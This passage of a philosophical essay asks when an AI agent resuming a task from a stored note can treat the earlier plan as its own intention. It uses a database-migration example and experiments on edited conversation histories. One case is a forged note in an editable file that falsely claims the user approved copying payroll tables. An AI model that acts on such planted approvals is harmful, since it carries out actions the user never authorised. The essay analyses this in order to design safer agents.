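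Three sessions that can all edit one website are a little like the two halves of the brain. They will overwrite one another's work unless they settle on one plan, which the note provides. If each session had its own copy of the website, they would not need a shared plan, even if the note and the sessions were the same. A newer model that takes over the website similarly needs to fit its work to what is already there, whether or not its character resembles the old model's.

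Two cooks in a small kitchen also need to coordinate, but they remain two people. Korsgaard can accept this, because she allows that a group can become an agent of a kind when it needs to act as a unit, so the plan might belong to the team. She has more difficulty with software that does the coordinating. If the website lets only one session edit at a time, the sessions' edits won't collide, but none of the sessions has decided anything. The lock keeps them in order from outside, much as the ropes kept Ulysses on course. Korsgaard holds that agents achieve unity by deciding from a single standpoint, and it is unclear whether any session does that when it follows the note.

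### When the same-agent answer applies

Nefsky and Tenenbaum's answer applies only if both the agent and the intention have persisted. If the agent is a single run, the answer applies only within a session. An agent that decides at its fifth step to leave the tests until last, and runs them at its fiftieth, is like the woman who keeps her intention until she reaches the library. If the agent is a thread, the answer also covers a conversation that resumes with its history intact.

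If the agent is the weights, the same agent is present in both sessions, but the weights contain no intention about this website, so the case is like that of the man who forgot about Tai Chi. The character can meet both requirements if enough of the intention carries over, which is easier to believe when the new session has a full transcript than when it has a few lines of notes.

The website agent has its best chance of using the answer if the agent is the model together with its files, because the plan then stays in a file that is part of the agent between sessions. But the answer applies only if a stored plan can be an intention while no model is reading it, and the example of Otto's notebook showed that plans meet this requirement less easily than beliefs do.

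On this view, a newer model weakens the claim that the resumed agent is the one that made the plan, but doesn't necessarily make it false. If a developer upgrades the model but keeps years of detailed files, more of the agent may remain than if she keeps the model and deletes everything except a to-do list. Having several copies at once causes a different problem. If they are all one agent, each can say "I decided to build the form", but none of them can tell from that whether to start work or leave it to another copy.

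## When a resumed AI agent's plan counts as its own intention

A new session has to decide how to treat the note it finds, even if no theory of identity can settle whether the same agent wrote it. Most accounts of what makes a plan one's own don't require an answer to that question. Under these accounts, whether the plan is the session's own depends on what the note contains and how it got there, as different versions of the database migration example show.

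### One migration, five notes

Suppose the agent has copied 60 of the 200 tables when its session ends. The next session finds a note about what to copy next, in one of five versions:

- The note with reasons comes from an earlier session of the same model. It puts the orders table next, in small batches, and adds that larger batches failed on the last three tables.
- The bare note comes from the same earlier session but gives only the step: orders table next, small batches.
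- The other model's note has the same step and the same reasons, but a different company's model wrote it before the user switched.
- The forged note puts the payroll tables next and adds that the user has approved this. Someone with access to the file wrote both lines, and the user has approved nothing.
- The outdated note matches the note with reasons and was right at the time. Overnight, however, staff began entering orders in the new database, and copying the old table would overwrite them.

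Each time, the session reads the note, raises no objection and starts copying. This comparison of the accounts assumes that the session has at least quasi-intentions and could have objected if something had seemed wrong.

The same-agent account in the table is Nefsky and Tenenbaum's, and the exclusionary-reason account is Ferrero's. A "yes" for Ferrero means the session can treat the earlier decision as its own and act on it without deliberating again. On the non-rejection account, a plan is the agent's own if the agent could have rejected it and didn't. Historical accounts, such as Mele's and Christman's, add a condition about how the agent came to have the plan.

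| Note | Same agent | Exclusionary reason | Non-rejection | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasons | Depends on what the agent is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bare | Depends on what the agent is | Only with other grounds for trust | Yes | Yes |
| Other model's | Usually no | No, but it may be good advice | Yes | Yes |
| Forged | No | No | Yes, until it finds out | No, if it would reject the step on learning of the forgery |
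| Outdated | Depends on what the agent is | No | Yes, until it finds out | Yes |

### Where the accounts disagree

The note that gives reasons is a problem only for the same-agent account. If each run is a separate agent, Nefsky and Tenenbaum would have to treat even an excellent note as advice. But a session that knows why larger batches failed can form the same intention for itself, so the problem is less serious than it seems.

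The bare note raises no new problem for Nefsky and Tenenbaum, since a person can keep an intention after forgetting her reasons for it. Ferrero also allows an agent to act on a decision without recalling the case for it, but he thinks she should be able to trace the decision back to her original assessment, or at least say when and where she made that assessment. The session can do neither with the bare note, so it needs some other reason to trust the earlier session, such as a good record on the first 60 tables.

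The new session also can't tell how much thought went into the step. Perhaps the earlier session put orders before invoices only because it had to start somewhere. Ferrero argues that an arbitrary choice between equally good options has no authority later. In his example, a driver has offered a friend a lift to a party and has two equally good routes. He can change his mind about the route as often as he likes until he tells the friend where to wait. In the same way, the new session can start with invoices unless the earlier one has already done something that depends on the order, such as telling the warehouse that orders would be ready first.

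In the case of the other model's note, the dispute is partly about words. Everyone can agree that the session has an intention once it takes the matter as settled and starts copying. Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny only that this is the old intention carried forward. Ferrero's condition about a shared practical standpoint matters more. If the other model prioritised speed over avoiding errors, the new session has less reason to rely on that model's judgement, however clearly the note explains its reasons.

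The accounts differ most on the forged note. Nobody working on the migration decided to copy the payroll tables, so there is no earlier intention to carry out. For Ferrero, the inaccurate record gives the session no valid reason to act, though the session may be blameless in thinking that it does. On the non-rejection account, the step is the session's own because the session accepted it and could have refused. Christman would ask whether the session would reject the step if it learned where the step came from. Mele's complaint about the brainwashed philosopher applies less clearly, because the forger deceived the session about one fact without changing its values or judgement. The session is most naturally described as having a new intention of its own, based on a false belief about what the user wants.

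Nothing is wrong with the outdated note's history, so the historical account doesn't rule it out. A person walking to a restaurant that closed an hour ago still intends to eat there. Ferrero's "no" is about the plan's authority. The new session could learn something from the new database that its predecessor couldn't have known, and it would then reach a different conclusion.

### When approval comes too easily

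The non-rejection account has a "yes" in every row of the table, which suggests the objection that a model's approval of this particular note means nothing if the model would approve whatever its context contains. The objection is plausible, because models almost never objected to replaced turns when Wang and colleagues only asked them to continue a conversation.

Ferrero has a similar worry about people. If an agent uncritically accepts all her past decisions, even the bad ones will influence what she does, and she will become an instrument of her past self.

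He doesn't conclude that she must examine each decision. People normally accept an earlier decision just by not calling it into question, and he counts this as an exercise of rational control because they stay alert to at least the most obvious reasons for doubt. So when she doesn't question a decision, that counts as rational control if she would question it given good reason.

We can apply the same test to a session that has accepted a note. Suppose someone tells it that the payroll approval is a forgery, or that staff are now using the new database. If it would carry on regardless, its endorsement of the plan was worthless. Stopping would show that the endorsement depended on what had made the plan look sensible.

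The test needs refinement, because a false belief about a plan's origin isn't always a reason to drop the plan. If the session thinks its own model wrote the note that gives reasons and then learns that another model did, the plan is still good because the failures with larger batches are still in the log. The payroll plan is different because it rests entirely on an approval that never existed.

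An agent that drops its plan at any interruption would also pass a crude version of the test. To rule this out, we can compare its response to relevant and irrelevant news:

*S* = P(drops the plan | relevant news) − P(drops the plan | irrelevant news)

Suppose one agent stops in 90 per cent of runs when told about the forgery and in 85 per cent when told that somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the note. Its score is the difference, 0.05. Another agent that stops in 80 per cent and 10 per cent of runs, respectively, scores 0.7, although it misses more forgeries.

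A harder problem is that the news is also text in the model's context. A model that believes whatever it reads will believe the note, then believe the message calling it a forgery, and so score well while being as gullible as the objection claims. The test should therefore include false alarms, in which a message calls a genuine approval a forgery but the model can check the user's original message. It should also sometimes leave the changed fact in the database for the model to find.

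Even a high score wouldn't prove that the plan is the session's own, since a short script could also halt whenever someone withdrew an approval. The test answers the objection that approval is worthless, but it doesn't show whether the session has a practical standpoint, which matters to anyone who thinks endorsement requires one.

### How much of the test researchers have run

Existing experiments cover parts of this. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model about prefills, they told it there was a 50 per cent chance of one and suggested signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style or phrasing that the model wouldn't naturally choose. But the model judged whether there was a prefill only after finishing its answer, when it could no longer change what it had written.

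Models that received advance warnings from Wang and colleagues went against the inserted text more often. The warnings also caused false alarms, so some of the effect may have been general suspicion. They raised only a possibility, whereas the session in the migration would learn that a particular line is false.

Wang and colleagues also gave models histories in which they seemed to have already begun seriously harmful actions. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of these histories. But the study had no genuine harmful histories for comparison, and a model trained to behave well might disown even those. In a milder case, the earlier turns showed the model boasting about identity theft and other frauds. Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said that it wouldn't really say such things. It would probably have refused even if it had written those turns itself, so the refusal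 doesn't show that their origin mattered to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents respond to changed facts. Only some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested switched goals when the system prompt changed. But in the experiments with edited histories, GPT-5.5 relied partly on the state of the database, not just on its own record.

None of these experiments gives a new session a note, lets it accept the plan, and then compares how it responds to relevant news, irrelevant news and false alarms. Researchers could run that test with existing tools. Until they do, a session's acceptance of a note is weak evidence that it would have refused a bad one, and models may differ in whether they would refuse.

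### Adopting a plan and carrying out an instruction

One could argue that the session has no plans of its own, because the user asked for the migration and the session is only following instructions. Decisions and commands both give an agent a reason to act without weighing the matter again, but Ferrero distinguishes them by what gives that reason its force. A decision has force only if the agent would reach the same conclusion herself in good enough conditions, while a command has force if the person who gave it was entitled to, even if the recipient would have chosen differently.

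In the migration, the user decided that the tables should move and that payroll should wait for her approval, while the agent chose small batches itself as a means. If a later session finds that medium-sized batches also work, it can switch without asking anyone. If it thinks the payroll tables should go first, it can suggest this to the user, but it can't make the plan acceptable by adopting it.

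This also explains why acting on the forged note is wrong, whether or not the plan counts as the session's own. A note can record an instruction, but the authority comes from the user, and she never gave this one. Even if the session fully endorsed copying the payroll tables, it would still not have permission to do it.

Cancelling an instruction can show whether an agent has adopted the aim behind it or is only carrying it out. A volunteer who counts hedgehogs for a charity may go on counting after the charity drops the survey, because she now wants to know how the hedgehogs are doing. Someone who counted only because the charity asked has no reason to continue. Most users would want their agents to find good means, as the volunteer does, but to stop when told to. A developer could express this with Cohen and Levesque's relativized goal, by letting the agent drop the migration once the user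 no longer wants it.

### Who is answerable

Ferrero distinguishes two ways of criticising someone who acts on an earlier decision. She may have relied on it when she wasn't entitled to, in which case she was at fault even if things went well. Or she may have had every reason to rely on it, although the decision was wrong. He thinks she is accountable in the second case too, because she accepted the decision. Anyone who delegates takes this risk, including someone who delegates to herself.

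If a session could be accountable in this way, adopting the plan for small batches would make it responsible for its predecessor's reasoning as well as its own copying. When it carries out a user's instruction, the user is responsible for what she asked for. The session is responsible only for how it does the job and for going ahead when it could see that the job was harmful, like the man who went on pumping poisoned water.

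People have to answer for what an agent does, whether or not software can. The company that lets an agent choose its own batch sizes should answer for the choice, since nobody else made it. A user who asks the agent to move a table she had no right to move should answer for that request. Most of the blame for the forged note belongs to the forger, but some belongs to whoever let a line in an editable file count as the user's approval. The blame for the outdated note belongs to whoever moved the staff to the new database without pausing the migration, and perhaps to whoever set up the agent to resume without checking.

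Being answerable can also mean being able to explain one's actions. If the user asks why the copying is so slow, a session that has the note with reasons can explain. With the bare note, it can say only that it is following the file, and someone else will have to find out why.

### What developers tell agents about their notes

Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction to read what is stored, and an agent can follow that instruction and still decide against a stored plan. But the tool can spare the agent from retracing earlier decisions, as Anthropic intends, only if the agent usually treats the decisions in its notes as settled.

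*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls what an agent keeps in its context during a long task. At every step, the agent rewrites a short note with five fields, including what it has done, what is still open and what to do next. The software stores the original results separately and brings back the ones the agent seems to need.

In the version for a phone company's helpdesk, the prompt describes the entry for what to do next as "one revisable next step, not a commitment to the previous plan". If a fix hasn't worked, the agent should go back to the company's procedures instead of assuming that its note covers every possible cause. The prompt also treats the agent's earlier messages as records of what it asked for or committed to, not as proof that anyone did it. An agent that told a customer to turn off airplane mode has to wait for the customer's reply before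 treating the step as done.

On Bratman's theory, an intention is a commitment, so an agent that follows this prompt finds a proposal in its note and forms an intention when it acts. But the same entry is called the "next intended operation" elsewhere in the prompt, so the wording probably doesn't reflect a theory of intention.

The prompt still requires the agent to keep the customer's unsolved problem open when its plan has run out, and the agent shouldn't repeat checks it has completed. The agent is therefore firmly committed to its goal but willing to change its plan, which makes sense when someone else sets its goals. This is almost the reverse of the agent that interested Rao and Georgeff.

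It is hard to say how much the wording helps. The table shows how many of 40 helpdesk tasks three models completed with CarryOn and with their full history.

| Model | Full history | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25 | 31 |

In 107 of the 120 CarryOn runs, the earlier messages and results were short enough for the software to keep them all, so the two smaller models probably gained mainly from the note and its instructions, not from the selection of old results. But Li and colleagues ran each task only once, and they didn't test the sentence about revisable steps separately. When they removed the note, success fell from 79.8 to 66.1 per cent, but this was on a different set of tasks, where the prompt doesn't include that sentence. Each test also took place within a single task, so the prompt's effect on a new session is unknown.

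One of their examples shows why it helps to keep original results alongside a revisable note. An agent had to approve its user's payment requests from roommates, and its note gave the number as eight. The original list, still in its context, contained nine, so the agent corrected the note and approved them all. Another agent, working from a compressed summary that omitted two requests, approved only seven.

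### What a note should contain

A session's endorsement of a plan is informed if it knows enough to recognise what would count against the plan. For the migration, a note could provide this in four short entries:

| Entry | Example | What the session can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Tuesday's session, same model | Look for the entry in the log and judge whether it shares the author's priorities |
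| Reasons | Larger batches failed on three tables | Tell whether new information matters |
| Scope | Small batches for all remaining tables; order of tables arbitrary; payroll excluded until the user approves | See what it can change without asking |
| Review | Before each copy, check whether staff are using the new table | Catch an outdated step before it does harm |

The reasons recorded in the note should mention anything the earlier session knew about but had no time to investigate. Ferrero points out that people often have to stop deliberating before they have considered everything, and that their decision sets the rest aside. Suppose the earlier session saw a warning about disk space and decided to carry on anyway. If the note doesn't mention this, the next session may treat the same warning as new and reopen a question the earlier session had settled.

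Conditions for review can also specify what to ignore. If brief connection errors are nearly always harmless, a rule to disregard them will prevent a lot of pointless checking. Ferrero accepts that someone with such a policy will occasionally dismiss a real warning, but thinks they can still be justified in relying on their decision.

To train the part of CarryOn that selects old results, Li and colleagues labelled successful runs in a fuller format. Each rule has a status (open, satisfied, violated or unknown), a list of the steps that support the status, and an entry for what must not happen before the rule is satisfied. The labeller can mark a rule as satisfied only if it cites evidence. In this format, the payroll restriction would be an open rule that must be satisfied before any payroll table is moved. To mark it as satisfied, the forger would have to cite a message from the user, and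 the session could check for that message.

Longer notes don't always help an agent complete more tasks. When Li and colleagues limited an agent's notes to 64, 128 or 256 words and punctuation marks, it completed 130, 134 and 131 of 168 tasks, respectively. A resumed agent may also ignore what it reads. For example, the inbox agent sometimes ignored the user's restriction even after the software restated it.

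Naming the author has a drawback too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Khullar and colleagues in which models judged actions more favourably when the actions appeared to be their own, so a session that sees its own model's name on a note may check the note less carefully. A forger can also type any name. A familiar style isn't reliable evidence of authorship either, since models in Wang and colleagues' tests detected fewer insertions when the inserted text imitated their own answers. Before acting on a line such as "user has approved payroll", the session should look for the approval somewhere a forger couldn't have edited, or ask the user.
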